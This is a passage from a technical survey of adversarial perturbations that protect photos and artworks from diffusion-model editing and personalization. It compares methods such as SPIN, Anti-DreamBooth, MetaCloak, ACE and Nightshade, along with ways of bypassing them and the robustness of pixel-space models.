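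These results used a large perturbation budget of 0.1, which is about 26/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1 and 13/255 if from −1 to 1. At half that budget, the identity scores were 0.40 and 0.36. The paper's comparison with older methods is rough, because those methods attack DreamBooth or InstructPix2Pix, while DeContext attacks Kontext.

The effect also varied with the instruction. The identity score dropped to 0.07 for "Make this person very angry" but only to 0.36 for a prompt about looking in a mirror. DeContext did worst when the prompt described an elaborate new scene. When the prompt described a mountain hike with a climbing pose, a backpack and snowy peaks, the model relied mostly on the text even without any perturbation. Its attention to the source was already low, so the perturbation had little to remove and changed only details such as the person's size. This gap matters because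 putting a real person into an invented scene is one of the main things that owners of portraits want to prevent.

### SPIN and the predicted final picture

An image owner cares about the finished edit, which PhotoGuard's attack on the whole diffusion process targets directly. That attack took 311 seconds per image in Gu and colleagues' measurements on an RTX 5090. Methods that target noise predictions, features or attention weights need less compute, but later denoising steps may correct the errors they cause. SPIN, Gu and colleagues' own method, is a compromise that estimates the finished edit from an early step.

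A single noise prediction is enough for such a guess. For a model that predicts noise, one can solve the noising formula for the clean latent. For a flow-matching model whose prediction is $v_\theta$, the calculation is simpler still:

$$\hat z_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;n_\theta(z_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \hat z_0 = z_t - t\,v_\theta(z_t,t)$$

With a perfectly trained network, the guess would be the average of all the clean latents that could have led to $z_t$. Early guesses are therefore vague, but the early steps determine the picture's layout.

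SPIN first edits the clean image once in full and keeps the final latent $z_{\mathrm{ref}}$. At every PGD step, it runs the beginning of the edit on the perturbed image, then adds different random noise to create four branches. It projects each branch to a clean latent and computes the average cosine distance to $z_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It then backpropagates this distance through the few denoising steps and the encoder to the pixels. Using several branches should keep the perturbation from fitting one particular course of the edit. SPIN takes 20 steps of 1/255 and limits the perturbation to 8/255.

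The table shows the share of edits that two language-model judges counted as stopped, on Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3) and InstructPix2Pix (IP2P). "New" instructions were not used to compute the perturbation. Times are for SD3.

| Method | SD3, same instruction | SD3, new | IP2P, same instruction | IP2P, new | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, encoder | 58% | 67% | 83% | 82% | 8.4 |
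| PhotoGuard, whole process | 66% | 64% | 83% | 81% | 311.0 |
| Score distillation | 64% | 69% | 86% | 84% | 10.7 |
| AdvDM | 84% | 68% | 85% | 82% | 14.9 |
| Mist | 56% | 66% | 86% | 83% | 25.6 |
| SIFM | 82% | 69% | 91% | 85% | 19.3 |
| SPIN | 90% | 85% | 94% | 91% | 16.0 |

SPIN's lead is largest on SD3 with instructions the perturbations were not prepared for, which is the case that matters most. By most measures, its perturbations were also slightly less visible than those of the other methods in the table, with a PSNR of 35.4 dB. The absolute percentages need some caution, because Mist, score distillation and the encoder version of PhotoGuard also did better on SD3 with the new instructions. This suggests that the editor fails more often on those instructions regardless of the perturbation.

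AdvDM reached 84% on SD3, which, like Kontext, is a transformer trained by flow matching. Neither the architecture nor the training method alone can therefore explain why raising the training loss failed on Kontext. The results may differ partly because Gu and colleagues counted unusable edits, while Shen and colleagues measured whether edits preserved the face.

Most of SPIN's strength comes from the one-step guess. On SD3, the average cosine distance between the final latents of clean and protected edits was 0.06 with random noise of the same budget, 0.28 with the guess and one branch, and 0.31 with four branches. With new instructions, the extra branches raised LPIPS between the edits from 0.51 to 0.55 on InstructPix2Pix but left it at 0.57 on SD3. They also increased the time per image on SD3 from 10.5 to 16 seconds.

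## Perturbations that must survive training

To prevent editing, an image owner can compute a perturbation on the same model that will process the picture. But with personalisation, the model the owner wants to spoil does not exist yet, and its weights will depend on the perturbation.

### An optimisation with two levels

Let $x_1,\dots,x_N$ be a person's clean photographs and $\delta_i$ the perturbation of photograph $i$. Le, Phung and colleagues, in *Anti-DreamBooth*, state the owner's problem in roughly this form:

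$$\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\sum_i L(\theta^*, x_i)\qquad\text{where}\qquad \theta^*=\arg\min_\theta\sum_i L_{DB}(\theta,\,x_i+\delta_i)$$

The lower level, on the right, is the model user's training run, where $L_{DB}$ is the DreamBooth loss. The upper level is the owner's objective, which is to make the trained model predict noise badly on the clean photographs. The owner's real aim is to make the model's portraits unusable, but there is no formula for that, so the objective uses poor noise prediction as a proxy.

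The perturbation appears in the upper loss only through the trained weights $\theta^*$. For any fixed set of weights, $L(\theta,x_i)$ does not depend on $\delta$ at all and its gradient is zero. The owner therefore needs to know how the trained weights would shift if a pixel changed. One training step with learning rate $\beta$ is $\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\beta\nabla_\theta L_{DB}(\theta_k,x+\delta)$, and differentiating it gives

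$$\frac{d\theta_{k+1}}{d\delta}=\big(I-\beta\,\nabla^2_\theta L_{DB}\big)\frac{d\theta_k}{d\delta}-\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 L_{DB}}{\partial\theta\,\partial\delta}$$

Each training step depends on all the earlier ones, so computing the exact gradient requires backpropagation through the entire run. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2023) point out in *MetaCloak* that doing this for about 1,000 steps would take more memory than most machines have. The denoiser of Stable Diffusion 1.5 has about 860 million weights, so storing the weights alone after each step, at two bytes per weight, would take 1.7 terabytes. Even then, the gradient would be exact for only one training run, and the owner does not know the model user's prompt, random noise or starting model.

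### Anti-DreamBooth

Le and colleagues get around the zero gradient by changing the upper loss. They raise $L(\theta',x_i+\delta_i)$, the loss of a surrogate model $\theta'$ on the perturbed photographs, which depends directly on $\delta$, so ordinary PGD works. A perturbation with a high loss on a surrogate is not guaranteed to leave the trained model with a high loss on clean photographs, so this has to be tested by experiment.

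Their two procedures differ in the choice of surrogate. In Fully-trained Surrogate Model Guidance (FSMG), the owner runs DreamBooth on a separate set of clean photographs of the same person and computes every perturbation against the finished model. This is simple, but the surrogate has learned the face from clean pictures, which the model user's model never will. Alternating Surrogate and Perturbation Learning (ASPL) tries to follow the model user's training more closely:

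1. Copy the surrogate and train the copy briefly on clean photographs.
2. Use the copy to raise the denoising loss on the photographs to be published.
3. Discard the copy and train the surrogate itself briefly on the newly perturbed photographs.
4. Return to line 1.

The researchers tested both on 50 people from each of two face collections, protecting four photographs of each person. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 with DreamBooth and asked for "a photo of sks person", where "sks" is the new word. The table shows how often a detector found no face, and the identity score when it found one. In the targeted versions, the perturbation pulls the model's output towards a single chosen image.

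| Perturbation | VGGFace2: no face | VGGFace2: identity | CelebA-HQ: no face | CelebA-HQ: identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 0.63 | 10% | 0.68 |
| FSMG | 56% | 0.33 | 34% | 0.48 |
| ASPL | 63% | 0.33 | 31% | 0.50 |
| FSMG, targeted | 7% | 0.58 | 6% | 0.64 |
| ASPL, targeted | 7% | 0.57 | 6% | 0.64 |

Both untargeted procedures clearly worked. In one study, 40 participants judged an average of 4.72 out of six portraits to be of good quality when the model had trained on clean photographs, and 0.42 when it had trained on photographs perturbed by ASPL. Le and colleagues conclude that ASPL is the better procedure because it imitates the real training. On these two measures, though, ASPL beat FSMG only in face detection on VGGFace2, and FSMG did slightly better on CelebA-HQ.

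The budget was 0.05, which is about 13/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1 and 6/255 if they run from −1 to 1. The measured PSNR of 34.6 dB corresponds to a typical change of just under five brightness levels, which fits 6/255 better. At a fifth of that budget, the perturbation barely affected either measure.

Including the training run in the computation takes longer, and whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on the score used. In Ye and colleagues' comparison at 16/255, PhotoGuard and Mist, which never train a surrogate, raised the FID of DreamBooth portraits slightly more than ASPL did. The ranking is different for identity scores. *Rethinking and Red-Teaming Protective Perturbation in Personalized Diffusion Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used a combined face-similarity score on which models trained on clean photographs scored −0.13. Training on PhotoGuard's images lowered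 it to −0.18, on AdvDM's to −0.27, on FSMG's to −0.43 and on ASPL's to −0.67. The test covered only four people, but the differences are large. A perturbation computed on a fixed model may reduce the quality of the portraits while leaving the person more recognizable.

### Unknown training runs and unknown prompts

MetaCloak addresses a flaw in ASPL's loop. The copy that supplies the gradient has just trained on clean photographs, but the model user will have only perturbed ones. Liu and colleagues instead train the copy on the current perturbed photographs, a few steps further than the surrogate, and compute the gradient there. That gradient gives some idea of how changing the perturbation now will affect the model a little later in training.

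A perturbation optimised against a single surrogate can also become too closely fitted to one course of training. MetaCloak therefore keeps a pool of surrogates at different stages of training and looks for a perturbation that works on all of them. It also blurs, crops or otherwise transforms the pictures at random before computing the loss, so the perturbation is less likely to depend on every pixel reaching the model unchanged. Liu and colleagues report that the perturbations also spoiled models trained by Replicate, a commercial service whose training process they could not inspect.

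This generality may make MetaCloak less effective when the model user trains in the ordinary way. In the test on four people, it lowered the face-similarity score only to −0.35, about half as far as ASPL did. But in Ye and colleagues' comparison, it did more damage than ASPL, as measured by FID, at perturbation sizes of 8/255 and 16/255.

The owner must also guess the prompt, because the denoising loss depends on it. Le and colleagues' results suggest that a perturbation computed for one prompt can still work against others, although Wan, Song and colleagues (2024) argue in *Prompt-Agnostic Adversarial Perturbation for Customized Diffusion Models* that it is useless against them. ASPL had not used the prompt "a dslr portrait of sks person", yet it raised the rate of missing faces on VGGFace2 from 21% to 76% for that prompt. It was less effective when the *training* prompt changed. When the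 model user trained with the "dslr portrait" prompt and then asked for a plain photo, the detector found a face in 93% of the outputs, and their quality was almost normal. They scored only 0.15 for identity, but the mismatch between the prompts may partly explain the low score, because the results include no clean run with the same pair.

Wan and colleagues replace the single prompt with a probability distribution over prompts. They begin with a rough description of the picture, encoded as a vector $c_0$, and adjust it to find the vector $\hat c$ that gives the lowest denoising loss. They then draw a new prompt vector at every PGD step from a Gaussian centred on $\hat c$ with variance

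$$\sigma^2=\frac{\lVert c_0-\hat c\rVert^2}{2\,\big[L(c_0)-L(\hat c)\big]}$$

The formula treats the loss as curving equally in every direction around its minimum. The method samples widely if the loss rises slowly between $\hat c$ and $c_0$, because many prompts then fit the picture about equally well, and stays close to $\hat c$ if the loss rises steeply. The paper reports better protection than prompt-specific methods on faces and paintings by six measures. Its main assumption is that a model user's prompt will probably describe the picture. This is reasonable for the training prompt but less so for later prompts, which may place the person in any setting. The random vectors also need not correspond to any sentence that someone could type.

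*Make the Most of Everything* designs its perturbation for the worst prompt instead of a typical one. It first searches for a prompt vector that makes the denoiser fail on the clean picture. It then perturbs the picture so that an ordinary prompt produces cross-attention outputs similar to those from that vector. The paper reports improvements of roughly 10% to 30% over earlier methods when the prompt, the new word or the model differs from the one the owner prepared for.

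### Pushing every picture towards the same error

An untargeted attack finds whichever error is easiest to cause in each photograph, so the errors from different photographs may partly cancel out during fine-tuning. Le and colleagues therefore proposed targeted versions of their procedures, but the table shows that these had almost no effect.

Zheng, Liang and Wu (2023), in *Targeted Attack Improves Protection against Unauthorized Diffusion Customization*, had more success with a different target. Their method, ACE, minimises

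$$\mathbb{E}_{t,n}\,\lVert s_\theta(z'_t,t)-\mathcal{T}\rVert^2$$

where $s_\theta$ is the denoiser's prediction for the perturbed picture and $\mathcal{T}$ is the same for every picture. The researchers took $\mathcal{T}$ from the latent of Mist's black-and-white repeating pattern, after tuning its contrast and the number of repeats. Like ASPL, ACE trains the surrogate as it goes. ACE+ adds a term that pulls the encoder's output towards the same target, and ACE* uses a second pattern designed on the same principles.

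Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with LoRA on sets of 20 pictures, with a perturbation budget of only 4/255. In the last two columns, a higher score means worse picture quality.

| Perturbation | Portraits: no face | Portraits: identity | Portraits: quality loss | Paintings: quality loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.69 | 20.7 | 22.9 |
| AdvDM | 4% | 0.71 | 24.5 | 34.0 |
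| ASPL | 33% | 0.48 | 33.6 | 46.7 |
| ACE | 100% | – | 31.5 | 40.5 |
| ACE+ | 7% | 0.58 | 35.7 | 48.5 |
| ACE* | 75% | 0.47 | 32.8 | 76.5 |

At 4/255, ACE left no detectable face in any portrait, but when the encoder term was added, nearly all the faces were detectable again. ACE also damaged picture quality slightly less than ASPL did, on both portraits and paintings. In a survey of 1,304 artists, respondents judged ACE's output worse than ASPL's in 55% of the examples, where chance would give 50%. These results show that targeting can be very effective, but not that it is generally better than ASPL.

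A target can also be something recognisable. In *Targeted Data Protection for Diffusion Model by Matching Training Trajectory* (December 2025), Lee, Koo and colleagues aim to perturb one person's photographs so that a model trained on them generates a different person. They argue that earlier targeted methods fail because each perturbation is based on the model at only one moment in training, and further training dilutes its effect.

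Their method, TAFAP, first fine-tunes a model on the target person's photographs and saves the weights at every step. It then picks a saved point $W_i$ at random, trains from there for $k$ steps on the perturbed photographs, and compares the result $W'_{i+k}$ with the point that training on the target's photographs had reached:

$$\frac{\lVert W'_{i+k}-W_{i+k}\rVert^2}{\lVert W_{i+k}-W_i\rVert^2}$$

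The ratio is 1 if the model has not moved from $W_i$ and 0 if the perturbed photographs have trained it exactly as the target's would. TAFAP backpropagates through all $k$ training steps to the pixels, so it solves a short stretch of the two-level problem instead of replacing it. This is feasible because $k$ is only 8 and training is limited to LoRA's small matrices, which take 3 MB per saved step.

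| Perturbation | Similarity to the owner | Similarity to the target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| ASPL, targeted | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Mist, targeted term only | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| ACE, targeted term only | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| TAFAP | 0.20 | 0.39 |

The detector found a face in every TAFAP portrait, and the portraits scored well for quality. The low figure for targeted ASPL comes from distorted faces. TAFAP's score of 0.39 is well below the 0.54 that a model reached for a person after training on clean photographs, and some of the portraits blend the two people. Mist and ACE ran without their other components here, so the comparison measures redirection and is weak evidence of which method protects best. In practice, the target would presumably have to consent or be invented, because a successful perturbation yields convincing fake portraits of them.

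### Why fine-tuning fails

Liu and colleagues, in a later paper with the same first author as *MetaCloak*, describe a shortcut that a model learns from perturbed photographs. The new word "sks" has hardly any meaning before training, so it could come to stand for either the person or the noise pattern that all the photographs share. The pattern is easier to learn, so the model produces it when the word appears in a prompt.

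Zheng and colleagues trace the failure to the denoiser's predictions. The perturbation makes the original model err in a certain direction. Fine-tuning reduces the error by teaching the model an opposite bias, which remains when the model generates a picture from scratch and there is no perturbation to correct. If every photograph causes the same error, the model can learn one fixed correction, which would explain why a shared target helps.

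Much of the evidence fits both accounts. Liu and colleagues observe that random noise of equal size does not spoil training, but both accounts require an optimised perturbation. They also embedded the pictures with CLIP and found that the embeddings of the perturbed portraits moved away from the region for "person" towards the one for "noise". But Stable Diffusion uses only CLIP's text encoder, so the denoiser never receives these image embeddings and the shift is at most a symptom.

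A better test of the shortcut is to give the model a separate word for the noise. Liu and colleagues added "with t@j noisy pattern" to the prompts for the perturbed photographs and "without t@j noisy pattern" to those for ordinary pictures of people. When generating images, they asked for the person "without" the pattern. The average of the identity and quality scores rose from −0.35 to 0.10, as the shortcut account predicts, because the model can associate "t@j" with the pattern and "sks" with the face.

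Two details weaken the conclusion. Models trained on clean photographs averaged only 0.01, so some of the gain must have come from something other than removing the shortcut. The treatment also steers generation away from terms such as "noisy" and "low quality", which could improve many pictures. The second detail is that the results depended heavily on the wording. If the treatment worked simply by giving the model a spare word for the noise, most rare words should work. But in a comparison of four phrases, "t@j noisy pattern" averaged 0.34, while "bhi noisy perturbation" averaged −0.61, which was worse than no treatment.

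The main evidence for a learned bias comes from Zheng and colleagues, who compared the original model's error on a perturbed picture with the fine-tuned model's error on a clean one. For ACE, the cosine similarity between the two errors was −0.30, so they tended to point in opposite directions. If the 16,384 entries (64 × 64 × 4) in each error were independent and the two errors were unrelated, the similarity would nearly always lie within 0.02 of zero. Neighbouring entries are not independent, especially with a repeating pattern, but −0.30 is probably not chance. However, squaring it gives 0.09, so a reversed copy of the original error accounts for only about 9% of the bias.

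Le and colleagues' targeted versions failed even though those perturbations all pushed in one direction too, which also counts against the simplest form of the bias account. A consistent error may help only if it is large enough and its reverse ruins a picture.

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer a third explanation in *CAT*, in which the encoder turns a slightly altered photograph into a badly distorted latent and the denoiser learns that distortion accurately. When they fine-tuned a model on a single picture until it had practically memorised it, the model reproduced the latents of perturbed pictures about as closely as those of clean ones. This would also explain why generated portraits look much worse than the perturbed photographs, which Liu and colleagues cite as evidence for the shortcut, since the denoiser is trained only on the latents and not on the photographs themselves.

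The noise-word experiment still suggests that some of the damage is tied to the new word, which would not be expected if distorted latents were the only cause. The explanations can also all be true, since a model could learn a distorted pattern, produce it through a bias in its predictions, and do so mainly when the prompt contains "sks". Measuring the bias with and without the new word in the prompt would distinguish the shortcut, which should largely disappear without the word, from a general fault in the denoiser.

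### Poisoning a word in a large training set

*Nightshade* (2023) deliberately creates a false association in models that train on huge collections of captioned pictures. A poisoned picture looks like a hat to a person and is captioned as one, but its perturbation gives it the features of another object, such as a banana. A model that trains on enough of these pictures learns to draw bananas when prompted for a hat.

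The attack needs surprisingly few pictures. Across four diffusion models, it succeeded in 70% to 80% of cases with 50 poisoned pictures and in more than 84% with 200. An attempt counted as a success if a CLIP classifier or a human judge found the wrong object in the output. With Stable Diffusion XL, the change was obvious at 100 or more pictures. After Stable Diffusion 2 was trained on 200 poisoned pictures, its cross-attention maps for "hat" highlighted the banana. So few are enough because even a very large training set contains relatively few pictures for any one word, and the poisoned ones all push that word towards the same wrong meaning.

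Nightshade corrupts what a model generates for a particular word, and it does so for every user. It does not protect the contributor's own pictures as Anti-DreamBooth is meant to, so the contributor benefits only indirectly, if developers become more careful about what they collect. It does little against someone who fine-tunes a model on one painter's work, which may be why Januseva and Zarina's respondents saw only a modest effect in that setting. A portrait owner, by contrast, may control all of the tiny training set, but the perturbation has to hide one particular face.

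### When some of the photographs are clean

Few people control every photograph of themselves, because friends post pictures and older ones may have been online for years. To test this case, Le and colleagues trained on four photographs per person and varied how many carried ASPL's perturbation.

| Perturbed photographs | Clean photographs | No face found | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 63% | 0.33 |
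| 3 | 1 | 50% | 0.43 |
| 2 | 2 | 29% | 0.53 |
| 1 | 3 | 8% | 0.61 |
| 0 | 4 | 7% | 0.63 |

When all four photographs were perturbed, the identity score fell by 0.30. The drop was a third smaller when one of the four was clean, two thirds smaller when two were, and almost zero when three were. Le and colleagues describe the protection as still effective when half the pictures are perturbed. This is true on average, but a model user can generate dozens of portraits and keep the best. With two clean photographs, 71% of the portraits had a detectable face, and those faces scored 0.53 for identity.

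For paintings, *Glaze*'s success rate held up much better when the team perturbed only a quarter of the training pictures. The two tests differ in almost every respect, including the number of pictures and the use of artists' ratings instead of a face-recognition network. The type of perturbation may also matter, because Glaze moves all of an artist's pictures towards one other style, so even a minority of them push the model in the same direction, while ASPL computes a separate error for each photograph. Nightshade's low sample counts are consistent with this explanation. For portraits, though, the ASPL figures are more relevant, and they suggest that an owner with several good photographs already in circulation gains little by perturbing new ones.

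### Trainers who adapt

All of these methods assume that the model user trains in the usual way. A user who suspects a perturbation could try to remove it from the pictures before training, or could change the training instead.

Peng and colleagues do the latter with contrastive adversarial training (ICML 2025). Despite the name, its loss is a plain reconstruction error, $\lVert\mathcal{D}(\mathcal{E}(x'))-x'\rVert^2$, where $x'$ is a perturbed picture. The model user adds small LoRA matrices to the encoder and decoder, trains them until the pair reproduces the perturbed pictures accurately, and then fine-tunes the denoiser as usual. The pictures still contain the perturbation, but the encoder now represents it accurately as a faint texture instead of turning it into a large error.

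This made the generated faces more like the real person against all nine protections tested. On CelebA-HQ, a score that combines face detection and identity rose from 0.16 to 0.57 for Mist, from 0.34 to 0.64 for AdvDM, from 0.47 to 0.66 for Anti-DreamBooth and from 0.50 to 0.64 for MetaCloak. Adapting the decoder alone had little effect, which fits the explanation that the harm is in the latents the denoiser learns from. The main results table has no row for clean photographs, so it does not show how much of the damage remained.

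Anti-DreamBooth and MetaCloak account for changes in the denoiser but treat the encoder as fixed. If the model user also trains the encoder on the published pictures, the owner would have to predict the outcome of that training too, which would add another unknown to the two-level problem.

In *Bypassing Copyright Protection in Diffusion-based Customization via Two-Stage Latent Feature Optimization*, Xu, Fang and colleagues (June 2026) introduced a method that corrects the latents and leaves the encoder unchanged. They had measured the protections' effects on DreamBooth training and found, for example, that Anti-DreamBooth raised the training loss on CelebA-HQ by 25%. The first stage of their method therefore adjusts each latent until it decodes to something close to the published picture and also has a low denoising loss, which reverses what AdvDM and its successors do. This tends to blur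 the picture. The second stage restores detail by decoding the latent, clipping every pixel to within a small distance of its value in the published picture, and re-encoding the result.

On CelebA-HQ, the method lowered the FID of portraits generated after training on Anti-DreamBooth's images from 364 to 168, slightly better than the 172 for clean photographs. The identity score rose from 0.26 to 0.45, compared with 0.47 for clean photographs. The method also slightly improved results on photographs with no perturbation, so it does more than undo the protection. Its advantage over cruder measures is smaller than these figures suggest, because adding Gaussian noise to the pictures before training also lowered the FID, to 187.

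AdvDM held up best against the two-stage treatment. The identity score for its images was still only 0.37 afterward. With textual inversion, the FID fell from 257 to 225, well above the 188 for clean photographs.

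## Which part of the model is vulnerable

A perturbation designed to disrupt the denoiser of a latent diffusion model reaches it only through the encoder, so either part could cause the degraded output. Pixel-space diffusion models have no encoder, so attacking them tests the denoiser alone. Xue and Chen (2024), in *Pixel is a Barrier*, attacked several such models and did them almost no harm. They conclude that the encoder makes latent diffusion models vulnerable and that denoisers themselves are robust.

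The argument has three premises: an attack that ruins the output of latent diffusion models fails on pixel-space models, the encoder can enlarge a perturbation about tenfold, and a denoiser can tolerate a perturbation because it was trained on noisy images. The evidence for the first premise is fairly good, but the other two explain less than they seem to.

### The same attack with and without an encoder

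Xue and Chen used PGD to raise the denoising loss, as AdvDM does, on three latent and three pixel-space models. They computed each perturbation on the same model that then edited the picture, so the image owner had full access to its weights. The edits used SDEdit, which adds some noise to a picture and then denoises it. They tested the two models trained on ImageNet (DiT and Guided Diffusion) on ImageNet photographs, and the other four on 400 cartoons, artworks, landscapes and portraits. The table gives the FID of the edited pictures.

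| Model | Denoiser works on | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT | latents | 131 | 167 | 186 | 220 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | latents | 44 | 114 | 178 | 225 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | latents | 45 | 113 | 179 | 226 |
| Guided Diffusion | pixels | 109 | 109 | 110 | 110 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage I | pixels | 186 | 187 | 188 | 188 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage II | pixels | 85 | 87 | 82 | 86 |

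At 8/255, the FID for Stable Diffusion 1.5 rose from 45 to 179. For Guided Diffusion it went from 109 to 110, and for the second stage of DeepFloyd IF it fell from 85 to 82. The type of network does not explain the difference, because DiT is a transformer while Stable Diffusion and Guided Diffusion both use convolutional denoisers.

The edits did change somewhat. At 16/255, the SSIM between the edit and the original picture fell from 0.66 to 0.57 for Guided Diffusion and from 0.84 to 0.76 for DeepFloyd's second stage. Part of this drop may come from perturbation that the edit did not remove.

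The DeepFloyd rows are weaker evidence than they look, which leaves Guided Diffusion as the most convincing case. DeepFloyd's first stage makes a 64 × 64 picture, and its second stage uses that picture as a guide to make a 256 × 256 version. Xue and Chen perturbed only the larger picture and held the small one fixed, so the second stage presumably still had a clean guide. For the first stage, edits of clean pictures already had an FID of 186, which makes further damage harder to see.

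The attack may have been too weak, because raising the denoising loss is only one possible objective and the random noise in each PGD step makes its gradient unreliable. Xue and Chen also tried PhotoGuard's attack on the whole editing process and a targeted attack by Zheng and colleagues. Both failed on pixel-space models, but Xue and Chen show only example pictures, without scores.

### What the encoder does to a perturbation

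The tenfold figure comes from the earlier paper on score distillation, which has the same first author. For images perturbed with AdvDM, PhotoGuard and Mist, Xue and colleagues divided the largest change in any latent entry by the largest change in any pixel value, after normalising both. The ratio could be as high as about 10.

This figure overstates the enlargement, because a latent has far fewer entries than an image. A 512 × 512 colour image has 786,432 pixel values, 48 times as many as the 16,384 entries in its latent. The overall length of a perturbation (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) grows with the square root of the number of entries. Even if every latent entry changed ten times as much as every pixel value, the perturbation would be only $10/\sqrt{48} \approx 1.4$ times as long. The actual increase in length is probably smaller, since the ratio measures only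 the largest change.

The size of the change alone therefore cannot explain why latent models fail and pixel-space models do not. It is more likely that latent models fail because the perturbed latent can represent a visibly different picture.

Xue and colleagues found some support for this when they decoded the perturbed latents without running the denoiser. The decoded pictures already resembled the finished edits. They were distorted and garish with AdvDM, and showed traces of the target image with Mist and PhotoGuard. Most of the damage was therefore present before denoising began. However, the resemblance partly comes from the editing method, because an edit that adds little noise keeps most of its starting latent.

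Removing the encoder from the attack tests the denoiser more directly. Xue and colleagues ran PGD on the latent and allowed each entry to change by 0.5. This allows a perturbation of length 64, slightly more than the 56 possible with 8/255 on the pixels. The denoiser's noise predictions still looked reasonable. This experiment has an advantage over Xue and Chen's table because it tests Stable Diffusion's own denoiser instead of a different model with different training data. But a reasonable-looking prediction at one step does not guarantee a good final image, since small errors can build up over many steps.

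*On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* seems to contradict this, because in Stable Diffusion 1.5 an attack on the denoiser's ResNet blocks did much more damage than one on the encoder. On the other models, measured by FID, the denoiser attack did more damage on Stable Diffusion 1.4 (193, compared with 173 for the encoder attack), about the same on Stable Diffusion 2.1 (217 and 218), and slightly less on InstructPix2Pix (176 and 181). In all four models, images matched the prompt less closely after the denoiser attack than after the encoder attack.

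These results do not establish which part is vulnerable, because every perturbation had to pass through the encoder. PGD can disrupt a ResNet block by finding pixels that the encoder turns into an unusual latent. The experiment compares objectives for computing a perturbation, and the most effective objective may measure damage in one component while exploiting a weakness in another.

### Can the noise hide the perturbation?

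Xue and Chen attribute the robustness of pixel-space models to their training. The denoiser has learned to handle Gaussian noise of every strength, so a small adversarial pattern mixed with that noise should not easily fool it.

Pixel by pixel, the noise is much larger than the perturbation, even in a light edit. If the edit keeps 75% of the signal's variance ($\bar\alpha_t = 0.75$, around step 165 in Ho and colleagues' schedule), the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 on the scale from −1 to 1. A change of 8/255 of the pixel range is 0.063 on that scale and shrinks to 0.054, so the noise is about nine times as large.

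A neural network, however, combines information from all the pixel values. If every value in a 512 × 512 colour image changes by the full budget, the length of the whole pattern is

$$0.054 \times \sqrt{786{,}432} \approx 48$$

The noise has a much greater total length, about 443, but it is spread randomly over all 786,432 directions. Its standard deviation along the pattern's direction is only 0.5, so the pattern is almost 100 times as large as the noise in that direction. Anyone who knew the pattern could detect it by multiplying the noisy image by it, value by value, and adding up the results. The picture itself would also contribute to the sum, but usually not much if the pattern looks like noise. Even in a 64 × 64 image, the size DeepFloyd's first stage uses, the pattern has a length of 6 and is 12 times as large as the noise in its direction.

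So the noise does not hide the perturbation in principle, and if the denoiser ignores the pattern, it must have learned to do so. A simple model shows how that could happen. Suppose that clean images vary along the pattern's direction with a standard deviation $s$, and that this variation is Gaussian like the noise. The denoiser with the lowest average error then keeps the fraction

$$\frac{\bar\alpha_t\, s^2}{\bar\alpha_t\, s^2 + 1 - \bar\alpha_t}$$

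of whatever the noisy image contains along that direction and treats the rest as noise. If clean images hardly ever contain such a pattern and $s$ is 0.05, the denoiser keeps less than 1% of it. If $s$ is 5, as it might be for a broad change in lighting, the denoiser keeps 99%. An ideal denoiser of this kind would erase a noise-like perturbation. It would pass on one that resembles ordinary variation between pictures, but a small change of that sort would normally make only a small difference to the result.

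Real denoisers are not linear filters and may not behave like this on unusual inputs. Random noise practically never has a component of 48 along a direction chosen in advance, since that would be 96 standard deviations, so training on noisy images hardly ever covers the inputs that an attack produces. Classifiers can tolerate large random changes and still fail on small optimised ones, and the same may be true of denoisers. Training on noise makes robustness plausible, but it has to be tested with attacks.

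Xue and Chen also used this apparent robustness to build a purifier, PDM-Pure, which adds a little noise to a perturbed picture and denoises it with DeepFloyd IF. Edits of clean pictures had an FID of 166. Perturbing the pictures with AdvDM at 16/255 raised it to 297, and purifying them lowered it to 161. With a latent diffusion model in place of DeepFloyd, the FID was still 300, which fits the view that the encoder is the weak part. But the perturbation was computed on Stable Diffusion, so its small effect on DeepFloyd does not show how DeepFloyd would cope with a perturbation designed for it.

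### An attack that works on pixel-space models

The direct reply was *Pixel Is Not a Barrier* (Shih, Peng and colleagues, AAAI 2025). Its method, AtkPDM+, adds noise to the clean and perturbed pictures, runs the denoiser on both, and pushes apart the features in the middle of the network rather than trying to raise the denoising loss. It measures the distance between the two sets of features from their means and covariances, much as FID does, but uses features from inside the denoiser.

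AtkPDM+ also uses a different budget, limiting the change in the features of VGG16, a network trained to recognise objects, instead of the change to each pixel value. It alters the picture indirectly, by encoding it with the Stable Diffusion encoder, adjusting the latent and decoding the result, although the model under attack uses no encoder. Since the decoder mostly produces natural-looking pictures, the changes tend to look like altered detail instead of added noise. In the simple model above, a denoiser would be least likely to erase changes of this kind.

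The method takes 300 steps, or about five minutes per picture on a V100 graphics card. Shih and colleagues tested it with SDEdit on three small models that generate only churches, cats or faces, using 30 pictures for each. They added noise up to step 500, where the picture has a weight of about 0.28 and the noise 0.96. The table gives the LPIPS distance between the original and perturbed inputs, and between their edits, which were made with the same random seed.

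| Pictures | Method | Change to the input | Change to the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Churches | AdvDM | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| Churches | AtkPDM+ | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Cats | AdvDM | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Cats | AtkPDM+ | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Faces | AdvDM | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| Faces | AtkPDM+ | 0.12 | 0.24 |

The AdvDM rows strongly support Xue and Chen. Although the perturbations were plainly visible, the edits were almost the same as before, and for faces they were practically identical. With AtkPDM+, a much less visible change to the input produced a larger change in the output. (The PSNR of the inputs stayed between 28 and 29.5 dB for both methods in spite of the obvious difference in visibility, so LPIPS is the more informative measure here.)

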